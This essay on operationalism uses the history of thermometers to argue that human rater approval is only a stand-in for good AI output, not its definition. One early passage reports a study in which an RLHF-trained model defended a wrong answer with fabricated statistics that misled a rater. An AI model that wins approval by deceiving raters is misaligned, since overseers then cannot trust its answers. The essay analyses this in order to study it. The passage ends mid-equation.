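# Operationalism in measurement and rater approval as a definition of good AI output

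## Measuring a quality and defining it by the measurement

Operationalism is the view that a concept means nothing more than the procedure people use to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman stated it in 1927, and most philosophers now reject it. People are still tempted to define a quality by its measurement, because it is much easier to agree on a procedure than on a meaning. This temptation has recently appeared in artificial intelligence, where developers train many systems partly on rater approval, the scores or choices people give when they judge a system's outputs. Approval is a way of finding out which outputs are good, but people can easily start to treat it as the definition of "good output".

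*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers to test how well judges of AI text cope with factual mistakes. The researchers had a language model write two answers to each question, then changed one to three facts, such as a number, name or date, in one of them and tried to leave the style alone. They also fixed any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer, so they could be almost certain which of the two was less accurate. In one pair, about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa, both answers fluently discuss Romanesque style, grey and white marble and unstable soil, but one gives the tower eight stories and the other nine. Three people then compared every pair. About 18 percent of their votes were ties. Of the rest, roughly 77 percent went to the more accurate answer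 and 23 percent to the one with the planted errors.

Suppose a rater picked the answer that gave the tower nine stories. Most people would say this was not a good answer, because the tower has eight. The two answers also differ a little in wording, so someone could defend the choice if the rater noticed the error and decided that the better prose outweighed it. That defense doesn't apply if the rater never noticed the error.

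*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) includes a case in which an AI system had to choose between two answers to a reading question about open-access journals and argue for its choice. It chose the wrong answer and supported it with economic figures that the paper describes as fabricated. The rater, who had three minutes and would earn twice as much for a correct verdict, wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The comment makes a false claim about the answer rather than reporting that the rater liked it.

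### What people want from an operational definition

An operational definition defines a term by a procedure for determining what it applies to. Engineers define Brinell hardness by the dent that a 10-millimetre steel ball leaves in a material under a fixed load. The psychologist Edward Tolman treated a rat's hunger as the time since its last feeding. In both cases, someone else can follow the procedure and get the same number without first deciding what hardness or hunger really is.

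The term "good answer" needs a measurable definition because people disagree about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short statements, from people in 75 countries, about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent of respondents, while most other values drew fewer than a quarter. Yet among those who asked for truth, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. A company can't wait for people to agree, but it can show them two outputs, record which one they pick, and have a result the same afternoon. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives as one of the main reasons the method works.

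### Meaning, measurement, stand-in

Two people can follow the same procedure exactly and disagree about its role. The procedure may define a term, measure something the term already means, or stand in for something that would be too slow or expensive to check.

Brinell hardness is defined entirely by its test, which presses a steel ball into a material and measures the dent. An engineer who asked whether the test measures Brinell hardness correctly would have misunderstood the term. Hardness in general can also be tested in other ways, such as by pressing a diamond point into the material. For some materials these tests behave differently from one another, so an engineer can sensibly ask which best predicts the stress that will permanently deform a piece of steel. That engineer is treating the tests as measurements rather than definitions. Tolman likewise used the clock as a stand-in for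 hunger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he never denied that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something related to it that he could control in an experiment. The philosopher Uljana Feest similarly reads many operational definitions in psychology as partial and temporary statements of which signs a researcher has decided to rely on.

The difference shows when a procedure's result conflicts with everything else people know about the quality. If the procedure defines the quality, there is no conflict to resolve. If it measures the quality, people look for a fault in the instrument. If it is a stand-in for the quality, people expect some mismatches. For example, when time without food stands in for hunger, a sick rat may have no appetite after a day without food, and the experimenter only has to decide whether such rats are common enough to spoil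 the results.

Rater approval can serve in any of these roles, and it is officially treated as a proxy. Wen and colleagues distinguish an answer's correctness from an individual rater's judgment under a time limit and from the score an automated imitation of the raters would give. Experts without a time limit can establish correctness, but at great expense. Lambert calls the training signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that the answer people choose is often not correct, only better than the alternative they were shown. Few people who build these systems would define a good answer as one that raters approve of.

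Researchers and companies are less careful in practice. Wen and colleagues complain that much research on training language models treats human evaluation as the de facto truth, and that companies use crowd ratings to train, evaluate and advertise their products. When the same kind of rating serves all three purposes, no separate measure remains that could show the ratings to be wrong. Rater approval then functions as the definition of good output, although nobody proposed it as one.

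For some qualities, a definition based on raters' judgments might be right. If nearly everyone who reads a reply finds it warm, it is hard to say what further fact could show that it was cold. But raters judge tone and facts with a single click, and whether a reply gives the correct number of stories in a tower does not depend on what raters think of it.

### A bathroom scale that is two kilograms off

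A woman who weighs 70 kilograms steps onto a bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much, so the display shows 72. That figure is a reading, the instrument's final state, and it describes the display accurately. "She weighs 70 kilograms, give or take half a kilogram" is a claim about her, and to infer it from the reading she has to assume something about the scale, the floor and her clothes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same distinction between an instrument's indications and the measurement's outcome. Its examples of indications include digits on a display and marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire. A rater's click is also an indication, because it is an event in the rating procedure and any conclusion about the answer has to be inferred from it.

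Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. This scale is very reliable, since it read 72 in all ten weighings. Validity is the degree to which a procedure measures what its users mean it to measure, so it depends on the use. The scale is valid for following a diet, because it shows a three-kilogram loss correctly, but not for checking whether a boxer meets a weight limit.

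Weighing herself ten more times would not expose the fault. She needs a separate reference, such as a certified 20-kilogram weight. The scale shows 22 kilograms for it, so she can subtract two from every reading. Laboratories routinely make similar corrections. A metal measuring rod expands with heat, for instance, and physicists use a theory of thermal expansion to allow for it. These corrections assume that the true value can differ from the reading. Philosophers who think measurable quantities exist independently of the methods for measuring them argue against operationalism on this basis. Without a value beyond the procedure, they say, it is difficult to explain what scientists mean by error or why they work to reduce it. If the woman had defined her weight as whatever this scale shows, she would weigh 72 kilograms and there would be no error to subtract.

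Raters, like the scale, can be reliable and still be wrong. If all three of Findeis's raters had preferred the answer that gave the tower nine stories, and preferred it again a week later, they would have agreed perfectly on a false answer, because the tower had eight.

Errors in ratings are more serious than a constant error, which doesn't affect comparisons. Two people weighed on a scale that adds the same amount to every reading still come out in the right order, and a rater who is equally generous to every answer can still pick the better of two. But the errors that researchers have found in ratings depend on what the answer looks like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them, and that automatic judges that imitate people favour longer answers. These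 errors are like those of a scale that adds two kilograms only to people in well-cut coats. Such a scale can put people in the wrong order, and subtracting the same amount from every reading won't correct it.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to compare answers from an early version of ChatGPT with answers written by human programmers. The participants preferred the human answers overall, but they overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39 percent of the time. Those who preferred a wrong answer explained that it was comprehensive and well written. A study of 12 people and a 2023 model is weak evidence about today's systems, though the participants' explanation concerns readers more than models. Missing errors in a well-written answer can do more harm in medicine than in programming. In *People over trust AI-generated medical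 responses* (2024), participants who did not know the source of medical advice found inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them.

### How approval trains a system

Unlike a bathroom scale, which doesn't change the person standing on it, rater approval changes the system that produced the answers. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to questions, show people pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and record which answer each person picks. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any piece of text a single number, higher for the sort of text that people tended to pick. The original model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Asking people about every new answer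 would cost too much, so the reward model replaces them, along with whatever weaknesses it has absorbed from their choices. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert, RLHF is currently one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, and it mostly concerns style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

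No step in this loop checks how many stories the tower has. If raters tend to pick confident, polished answers and miss the errors in them, the reward model learns to give confidence and polish high scores, and the system learns to produce them. One remedy is to judge factual accuracy without raters. *Position* (2026), a paper on what developers should aim for, proposes using forecasting scores and tests of calibration, meaning whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right. This is still an operational definition, but its result does not depend on how an answer strikes a reader. It suits questions whose answers eventually become known. Some work that developers hope to give AI systems, including AI safety research, has no such check readily available. For that work, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that "human approval does not indicate correctness."

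Both papers assume that approval can differ from correctness. Anyone who defines good output by approval gives up that assumption. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that, under operationalism, a method that defines a concept is automatically valid, so there is no point in asking whether it measures the concept well. This is harmless for Brinell hardness, but for AI output it means that Findeis's raters made no mistakes. In the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked by hand, 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Twice, a user chose the option with the most mistakes, which would be the best available answer under this definition.

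A developer who dislikes this result can give raters more time, let them use a search engine, or hire experts. People would ordinarily call these improvements. But if the rating procedure defines "good output", changing the procedure changes what the term means. The experts are then no better at recognising good output than the people they replaced, because they are identifying a different quality under the same name. And if approval defines good output, an approved output cannot be bad, so it is unclear what correcting the raters would mean.

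## Choosing a thermometer without knowing temperature, 1770s to 1840s

Eighteenth-century physicists could not check a thermometer against a certified temperature the way we can check a bathroom scale with a certified weight. Their thermometers were glass tubes of liquid that rose with warmth, but different liquids rose by different amounts, and only other thermometers could have shown which liquid to trust. Raters' choices raise the same difficulty wherever nobody can check an answer separately. Physicists still managed to discard some bad thermometers before they had an agreed theory of heat or knew any true value between the ends of the thermometer's scale.

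### Three liquids in one bath

Thermometer makers first needed two events that always happen at the same temperature. By 1797 they had settled on the freezing and boiling of water, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Thermometer*. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of the difference, and the manner of boiling seemed to matter too. This work did not require a numerical scale, because a tube with no numbers on it can show whether boiling water pushes the column to the same height every time.

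Measuring temperatures between the fixed points was harder. A maker puts the tube in melting ice and marks 0, puts it in boiling water or steam and marks 100, then divides the distance into a hundred equal parts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture slides on the book of the same name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, gives the readings of three such thermometers. Each row shows their readings in one bath.

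| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal divisions are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, and at most one of these three liquids can do that. Testing them means plotting each liquid's expansion against temperature, which already requires a thermometer. Every liquid expands perfectly evenly by its own scale, so the result depends on which liquid is in the thermometer. Water seems to expand unevenly when measured with a mercury thermometer, rising only 5 divisions over the first quarter of the scale and 43 over the last. With a water thermometer, mercury seems uneven instead, rising 25 divisions in the first 5 degrees and taking 43 degrees to rise the last 25. Rudnyi (2025) makes the same point about mercury and alcohol in *The Problem of Coordination*.

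This is the coordination problem, which Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. Physicists want to know a quantity X, here temperature, which they can't observe directly, so they observe another quantity Y, the height of the thermometer's column. To get from Y to X they need a law, X = f(Y). To discover or test that law they would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but their only values of X come from the law itself. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's remark that "there is no thermometer to settle that question!" before anyone has built one.

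The same steps apply when Y is a rater's click and X is the quality of an answer. Findeis and colleagues avoided the problem only by planting the errors themselves.

Chang distinguishes several attitudes to the table of readings. An operationalist (the word came much later) would say that mercury temperature, alcohol temperature and water temperature are separate quantities, so the different readings do not conflict. A simple conventionalist would accept any liquid, as long as everyone used the same one. A more sophisticated conventionalist would choose the thermometer that makes the laws of heat simplest, without supposing that it is the true one. A realist believes that temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it and that only one type of thermometer can read it correctly.

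Only a realist has to solve the coordination problem, and most investigators of the period wrote like realists. In *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, the physicist Ernst Mach complained that they kept looking for a real temperature behind the readings, "a sort of Platonic Idea of temperature".

### De Luc mixes hot and cold water

Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, published the most promising attempt to find the real scale in 1772. He mixed freezing water with boiling water, whose temperatures were set by definition, and calculated what the mixture's temperature had to be. Equal amounts should end up exactly halfway between the two. If a mass m₁ at temperature t₁ is mixed with a mass m₂ at t₂, the mixture should settle at (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂). Since this calculation does not involve a thermometer, De Luc could test any thermometer by comparing its reading in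 the mixture with the calculated temperature.

De Luc's scale ran from 0 at melting ice to 80 at boiling water, so the halfway mixture should have been at 40.0. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the olive oil thermometer 37.8, those with camomile and thyme oils about 37, saturated salt water 34.9, alcohol 33.7, and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury "for making thermometers".

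Mercury was also close at the other mixtures, never more than 1.4 degrees from the calculated value. But the errors followed a pattern. A change of five calculated degrees moved the mercury 5.3 divisions near boiling and only 4.6 near freezing, so by De Luc's own figures mercury was the best of the liquids but not exact. Encyclopaedia Britannica accepted that ranking in 1797, but it called his detailed figures too irregular to come from mercury alone, suggested that he had missed accidental causes, and noted that a Dr Crawford had not found the figures exactly true.

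John Dalton, the English chemist, had a more serious objection. De Luc's calculation assumes that water's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree, is the same at every temperature. If cold water needed slightly less heat per degree than hot water, the heat that the hot half gave up in cooling by one degree would warm the cold half by slightly more than one degree, and the mixture would settle above the midpoint. Until someone showed that specific heat was constant, Dalton wrote in 1808, "it is of little use to mix water" at the two fixed points to find the true middle. But showing this would require measuring the heat needed for equal rises in temperature, and an experimenter would need a trustworthy thermometer to know which rises were equal.

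Dalton thought that mixtures of hot and cold water were hotter than De Luc had calculated. He thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, and of temperature as its level in a container. When hot and cold water mix, their total volume shrinks slightly. Dalton took this to mean that the container had become narrower, so the same caloric stood higher. René-Just Haüy, a French natural philosopher, had used a different caloric theory in 1803 to reach the opposite conclusion. He held that some caloric makes a body expand without raising its temperature, so the mixtures had to be cooler than De Luc had calculated.

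The choice of thermometer depended on who was right. If Dalton was, mercury was less accurate than De Luc supposed. If Haüy was right and the halfway mixture was actually at 38.6, mercury was exactly right at that point. A larger correction, to 33.7, would have made alcohol right there instead. De Luc's experiment could not decide between these possibilities, because his readings fit all of them.

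### The case for air before Regnault

Caloric theorists thought gases were better suited to thermometers than any liquid. They reasoned that the particles in a gas are so far apart that they hardly attract one another, so little interferes with the expansion that heat causes. Dalton and the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac each announced around 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction of their volume when they warm up by the same amount. As Chang points out, this doesn't prove that gases expand evenly with temperature, although it made the idea attractive. The volumes of several gases could depend on temperature alone, and change identically, without following a straight line. Gay-Lussac himself admitted, in a passage that Mach quotes, that the common belief in the equal divisions of the thermometer rested on "no very positive fact".

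In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive a linear relation between the volume of a gas and its temperature. He let ρ stand for the density of the gas and c for the amount of free caloric in each molecule, the part that repels other molecules. In his theory, the repulsion between two molecules is proportional to c², and the pressure also depends on the density of the layers pushing against each other, which gives P = K₁ρ²c². He identified temperature with the density of free caloric in the surrounding space. Each molecule gives off and absorbs caloric at a rate that depends on ρc and on c, which gives T = K₂ρc². Eliminating c leaves P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so P = KT/V for some constant K. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is therefore exactly proportional to its temperature, and a gas thermometer with equal divisions is correct.

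Laplace's algebra is sound, but it starts from claims about how caloric, an invisible fluid, behaves inside and between molecules. Nobody could test those claims separately, so anyone who doubted the air thermometer could also doubt his premises. Physicists later abandoned the idea of caloric.

### Regnault tests thermometers against their own kind

In work he published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist collecting data on steam engines for the government, set a minimum requirement for a true thermometer without trying to decide which thermometer was true. He called the requirement comparability: a thermometer must give the same reading whenever the circumstances are the same, and all thermometers of its type must agree with each other.

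Earlier researchers had usually compared one type of thermometer with another. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit, for example, found that at about 300 degrees a mercury thermometer read more than 7 degrees higher than an air thermometer. According to the introduction to *The Expansion of Gases by Heat* (1902), a collection of papers by Dalton, Gay-Lussac and others, Dulong and Petit exaggerated the gap because they used too high a figure for the expansion of air. Even with an accurate figure, the comparison would have shown only that mercury and air thermometers disagree, whereas a disagreement between two thermometers of the same type counts against the type itself.

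Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, even though he had set them all to agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the air thermometer read 150, mercury in crystal read 150.4 and mercury in ordinary glass read 149.8. At 250 the two were almost 3 degrees apart, and at 350 the crystal thermometer read 360.5 and the ordinary one 354.0. The bulb and tube expand along with the mercury, and different glasses expand differently, so the height of the column depends on both materials. This was a problem even for a conventionalist, because letting mercury define the scale leaves open which glass to use.

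The air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault kept a quantity of air at constant volume and measured its pressure. If p₀ is the pressure at the ice point and p₁₀₀ the pressure at the boiling point, any other pressure p corresponds to a temperature of 100 × (p − p₀) / (p₁₀₀ − p₀). He varied the amount of air, so that one thermometer had a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at the ice point and another had 583 millimetres. At temperatures up to about 340 degrees, they differed by at most 0.29 of a degree. Mercury thermometers made of crystal and ordinary glass would have been roughly 6 degrees apart near 340 degrees.

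Regnault then tried other gases. *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter from an early twentieth-century handbook on measuring high temperatures, records that thermometers containing hydrogen and carbon dioxide stayed within about 0.2 degrees of the air thermometer, a gap that Regnault attributed to experimental error. A sulfur dioxide thermometer agreed with the air thermometer at 98 degrees, but it read almost half a degree lower at 137 and read 318 when the air thermometer read 321. (NYU's slides label this gas sulfuric acid, but the handbook calls it sulphurous acid, an old name for sulfur dioxide.) Regnault decided to use only air above 100 degrees.

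### Mercury inside the air thermometer

Regnault appeared to cheat at one point in this procedure. Part of the air in his apparatus sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, at a different temperature. To allow for that air he had to know how warm it was, and he measured it with mercury thermometers, the type he had just shown to be unreliable.

Chang defends him on several grounds. The tubes held very little air, so a mistake about its temperature could barely affect the result. Suppose the tubes had one percent of the bulb's volume, and a mercury thermometer's reading of their temperature was off by 0.3 degrees. With the bulb at 300 degrees, the result would be wrong by about a hundredth of a degree. The tubes also stayed fairly cool, and mercury thermometers had disagreed badly only at high temperatures. Between 0 and 100 degrees they differed from each other by 0.3 degrees at most, according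 to *Standard Scale of Temperatures*.

Chang also argues that Regnault tested the final readings against each other and did not rely on trust in the steps that produced them, so a serious fault in the mercury should have spoiled the agreement between the air thermometers. But every air thermometer relied on mercury in the same way, and an error that shifted them all equally would have left them in agreement. The small volume of the tubes is the stronger defense because it also limits the size of a shared error.

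### One bath, one temperature

Regnault could reject mercury without knowing the true temperature of any hot bath because he assumed that each bath had only one. Chang calls this the principle of single value, the principle that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If one thermometer shows 360.5 and another shows 354.0 in the same bath, at least one of them must be wrong.

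Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove this principle. A bath with two temperatures at once is not self-contradictory, as a married bachelor is. An experiment couldn't reveal one either, because physicists who saw two readings would blame the thermometers. People hold on to the principle because they can't accept as real anything that violates it, though Chang allows that the principle may be false.

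An operationalist can accept the principle but avoid Regnault's conclusion by saying that mercury thermometers made of crystal and of ordinary glass measure two different temperatures, and that a bath has a single value for each. Someone who defines good output by approval can explain away a disagreement between two panels of raters in the same way.

Regnault assumed far less than De Luc. If mercury had read 33 in the halfway mixture, De Luc could have blamed the mercury, or his assumptions that water's specific heat is constant and that no heat had been lost. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later made the general point that an experiment in physics tests a whole group of hypotheses together. Regnault had very few hypotheses to blame, but he risked getting no useful answer. Every type of thermometer could have failed his test, or several could have passed and still disagreed with one another.

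### What agreement could not prove

Air thermometers passed Regnault's comparability test, but this does not show that air expands evenly, because they could all share the same distortion. If every reading t from Regnault's air thermometers were replaced with t²/100, the fixed points would stay at 0 and 100, but 50 would become 25. Thermometers that gave the same reading before would still do so, and they would have passed the test on either scale. The test can show that a type of instrument has no consistent law linking its readings to temperature, but it can't identify the right law for a type that passes.

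The sulfur dioxide result also doesn't show which gas expands evenly. The handbook describes the gas's rate of expansion as varying as the temperature rises, but those temperatures come from an air thermometer. On a sulfur dioxide scale, air would be the gas that expands unevenly. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide agreed with air, which is some reason to suspect sulfur dioxide, but several gases could share the same distortion.

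In a book of 1896, Mach argued that temperature numbers rest on three conventions: people choose volume as the sign of how hot something is, they choose the substance whose volume they watch, and they choose a rule for turning volumes into numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly until people have picked a standard fluid, because before then "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning. Dulong and Petit had written that glass departs from uniformity at 300 degrees, and Mach asked by what criterion anyone could judge its uniformity.

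Dalton had already used a different scale, on which the temperature rises by ten degrees each time the pressure of a gas is multiplied by 1.0179. The numbers on this scale can go down forever without the pressure reaching zero, whereas on the ordinary scale a gas would reach zero pressure at about −273 degrees, which suggests a lowest possible temperature. Mach found nothing wrong with Dalton's scale, although it had fallen out of use, and he warned against mistaking the properties of a system of numbers for properties of heat. He thought the only sensible demand was for a scale that people could construct accurately and compare everywhere.

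Later measurements gave him some support. In the 1880s Pierre Chappuis, working at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, found that hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers differ systematically between 0 and 100 degrees, by less than a tenth of a degree. Regnault could not have detected differences that small. To define an exact scale, the bureau had to specify a gas, its starting pressure and how the gas would be used, and it chose hydrogen at constant volume.

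Convention does not explain why the gas thermometers agreed so closely. Physicists could choose air to define temperature, but that choice did not make a hydrogen thermometer read 228.88 in a bath where the air thermometer read 228.87. Isaac accepts that nobody can check the straight-line assumption from outside thermometry, but argues that this kind of convergence is evidence of something stable in the world. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid and Robert Millikan from the electric charge on oil drops, and these very different methods gave similar values. Agreement among gas thermometers is weaker evidence because they all work in much the same way. It makes it hard to believe that each gas measures a different quantity, but it doesn't show that equal steps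 in pressure are equal steps in temperature.

Only a theory in which temperature did not depend on any particular substance could give a reason to prefer one set of intervals. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed such a scale in 1848. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records that his experiments with James Joule eventually showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with it for practical purposes.

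## Extending and replacing the temperature scale, 1780s to 2019

Regnault tested his air thermometers only up to about 340 degrees, and mercury thermometers stop working at 356°C, where mercury boils. Pottery kilns reached around 1,000°C, according to the Victoria and Albert Museum, so eighteenth-century potters had no thermometer for the heat they worked with. The first thermometer invented by a potter gave absurd figures, and his critics used methods that were hardly better founded to show that the figures were wrong. Physicists later corrected even temperatures that had been right by definition, including the boiling point of water.

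### Clay blocks in a brass gauge

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to repeat his successful firings. Workmen's terms for heat (red, bright red and white) were too vague, so he recorded each experiment by its place in the kiln. But pieces from the top of the kiln in one firing were sometimes no hotter than pieces from the middle in another, and nobody with a different kiln could use his records. He also tried clay that changed color with heat, but gave it up because people see and describe colors differently.

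In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), Wedgwood proposed measuring high temperatures by how much clay permanently shrinks in a fire. He cut small blocks of Cornish clay exactly half an inch wide. His gauge had two straight brass sides, 24 inches long, set half an inch apart at one end and three-tenths at the other. An unfired block just fitted the wide end, and a fired one slid further in before it stuck. Each tenth of an inch along the gauge counted as one degree, for 240 degrees in all, and each degree corresponded to a loss of one six-hundredth of the block's original width. Zero was a red heat visible in daylight.

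With the gauge, he soon found differences in heat that the old words did not distinguish. Copper melted at 27 degrees and cast iron at 130, yet workmen called both a white heat. One glassworks made its flint glass at 114 degrees and another at 70, perhaps without either knowing of the difference.

A reading in this scale's own degrees could hardly be wrong. "Silver melts at 28" meant only that a block fired beside melting silver then slid to 28 on the gauge. But the scale depended on every block shrinking alike, and Wedgwood expected instruments made in different countries to "speak the same language". Regnault later demanded the same agreement of thermometers. Wedgwood's blocks fell short of it because they were difficult to reproduce, which NYU's slides list among the scale's main problems.

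### A silver bridge to 21,877°F

Wedgwood also wanted to know "what the heats meant by its degrees really are", meaning their values on the Fahrenheit scale. The clay only began to shrink at red heat, far above the range of mercury thermometers. He first hoped to join the two scales by weighing the clay, which lost weight steadily in boiling water and melted lead, but the loss sped up near red heat and he abandoned the idea.

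Wedgwood then used the expansion of silver to connect his clay scale to the mercury scale, in a paper that the Linda Hall Library dates to 1784. Silver expands at temperatures that mercury can measure, and it stays solid a little beyond red heat, where the clay has started to shrink. He matched the silver to mercury at the low end and to clay at the high end. One of his degrees equaled 130 Fahrenheit degrees and his zero was about 1,077°F, so a reading of W converted to 1,077 + 130W in °F. His hottest air furnace reached 160 degrees on his scale, which converts to 21,877°F.

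| | Wedgwood degrees | Converted to °F | Modern value, °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper melts | 27 | 4,587 | 1,984 |
| Silver melts | 28 | 4,717 | 1,763 |
| Gold melts | 32 | 5,237 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron melts | 130 | 17,977 | 2,100–2,190 |

The conversion rested on the assumptions that silver expands evenly up to red heat and beyond, and that clay then shrinks evenly all the way to 160 degrees. Wedgwood could not use silver to check the second assumption above 28 degrees, because silver melts there. By modern values, a Wedgwood degree equaled about 26 Fahrenheit degrees between red heat and melting silver, but only about 4 between melting silver and melting cast iron, so no single conversion factor could have corrected the scale. The French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau roughly halved the size of the degree, but the melting point of cast iron still came out near 8,700°F.

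Wedgwood connected his own degrees to the Fahrenheit scale because he assumed that a kiln has a temperature in the same sense as a cup of tea, although nobody could yet measure a kiln's temperature. Bridgman later warned against extending concepts in this way. But nobody could have called Wedgwood's figure of 21,877°F a mistake if he had treated clay heat as a separate quantity.

### What silversmiths already knew

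In 1821 the English chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that anyone who works with silver knows it melts soon after it turns bright red. On Wedgwood's converted scale, red-hot silver would have to get another 3,640 degrees hotter to melt, more than three times the rise from a cold workshop to red heat, yet melting it did not take that much more fuel.

*On the Measurement of High Temperatures*, an early nineteenth-century paper, makes a related complaint about Wedgwood's table, which has copper melting before silver. Anyone with a little practical experience of metals and crucibles should have known this was wrong. A person can check the order without a thermometer by heating both metals in one crucible and watching which melts first.

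Each objection rules out a figure using experience that people had before anyone proposed a scale, but neither gives the melting point of silver. Chang makes this a general requirement for extending a measurement, saying that the new standard should conform to any meaning the concept already has in the new range. He adds that the old and new standards should agree wherever both can be used. Wedgwood had tried to meet the second requirement by using silver to link the scales, but the link was inadequate for the conversion. Daniell's objection concerned the first requirement.

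### Poor methods that agreed

Chemists had several other ways to measure a furnace, and each depended on an assumption that they could not check at such temperatures.

One method was to drop a hot piece of metal into ice or cold water, measure how much ice it melted or how much it warmed the water, and calculate its starting temperature. This assumes that the metal's specific heat is the same when it is red hot as when it is cool. Another was to time how long the metal took to cool, which requires knowing the law of cooling. Daniell's instrument used the expansion of a platinum rod and assumed that platinum expands evenly. Others used air in bulbs of gold or platinum, but Regnault had not yet made his case for air thermometers, and even he did not test them at furnace heat.

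Most of these methods put the melting point of silver between about 1,700 and 2,200°F, though the records also include a figure of 1,000°F. The results differed by hundreds of degrees, but all were thousands of degrees below Wedgwood's figure. Chang argues that each standard was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

That agreement deserved some weight because the methods could go wrong for different reasons. For Wedgwood to be right, measurements based on the specific heat of metals, the law of cooling and the expansion of platinum all had to be wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. But the agreement was a much better reason to reject his figures than to accept the new ones. Two rival figures for the melting point of soft iron, 3,988 and 3,902°F, differ by only 86 degrees, yet both are at least 1,000 degrees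 above the modern range of 2,700 to 2,900°F. Panels of raters can likewise agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Temperature from an ideal engine

Temperature scales based on clay, platinum or air all define temperature by how one material behaves. Thomson instead based his 1848 scale on heat engines, which do work by taking in heat at a hot place and giving out heat at a colder one. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the efficiency of an ideal engine, one with no friction or other waste, depends only on the two temperatures and not on whether the engine contains steam or air.

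Thomson first defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing down through any one degree would produce the same amount of work. By his calculation, a bath at 200 on the air thermometer would be at about 180 on this scale. At the time he also assumed, like Carnot, that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel. The English physicist James Joule persuaded him that an engine turns some of its heat into work, so less heat comes out than goes in.

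In 1854 Thomson adopted a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Suppose an ideal engine takes 1,366 joules from boiling water, turns 366 into work and releases the other 1,000 into melting ice. The absolute temperature of boiling water is then 1.366 times that of melting ice. The definition gives only ratios, so people still have to choose the size of a degree. If they put 100 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, melting ice is at 100 / 0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

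Both of Thomson's definitions were independent of any substance, so physicists could not choose between them on that basis alone. In a passage quoted in NYU's slides, Thomson called the assumption behind the second "more convenient", after Joule conjectured that it would match air-thermometer temperatures measured from the point of zero pressure. The air thermometer therefore helped physicists choose the new standard, which they later used to correct air-thermometer readings.

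### Correcting the air thermometer

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson needed a real instrument that would give nearly the same temperatures. He and Joule argued that an ideal gas would give exactly the same ones, because when such a gas expands at constant temperature, all the heat it takes in becomes work. In a real gas the particles attract one another a little, so some of the heat goes into pulling them apart.

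To find out how much this mattered, Joule and Thomson forced gas through a narrow opening, where it expanded without taking in heat. An ideal gas would come out at the temperature it went in, while air comes out slightly cooler. They calculated from the amount of cooling how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The two agree at 0 and 100 degrees because Joule and Thomson set them to. At 40 degrees the air thermometer read 40.04, at 200 it read 199.82, and at 300 it read 299.59.

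By these figures, Regnault's air thermometers shared an error of about 0.41 degrees at 300 degrees. This was larger than any disagreement he had found between them, and comparing them with each other could not have revealed it.

The correction looks circular, because Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers. A method that NYU's slides credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier (1887) shows why this does less harm than it seems to. They wrote the behavior of a real gas as

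pv = (1 − φ)RT

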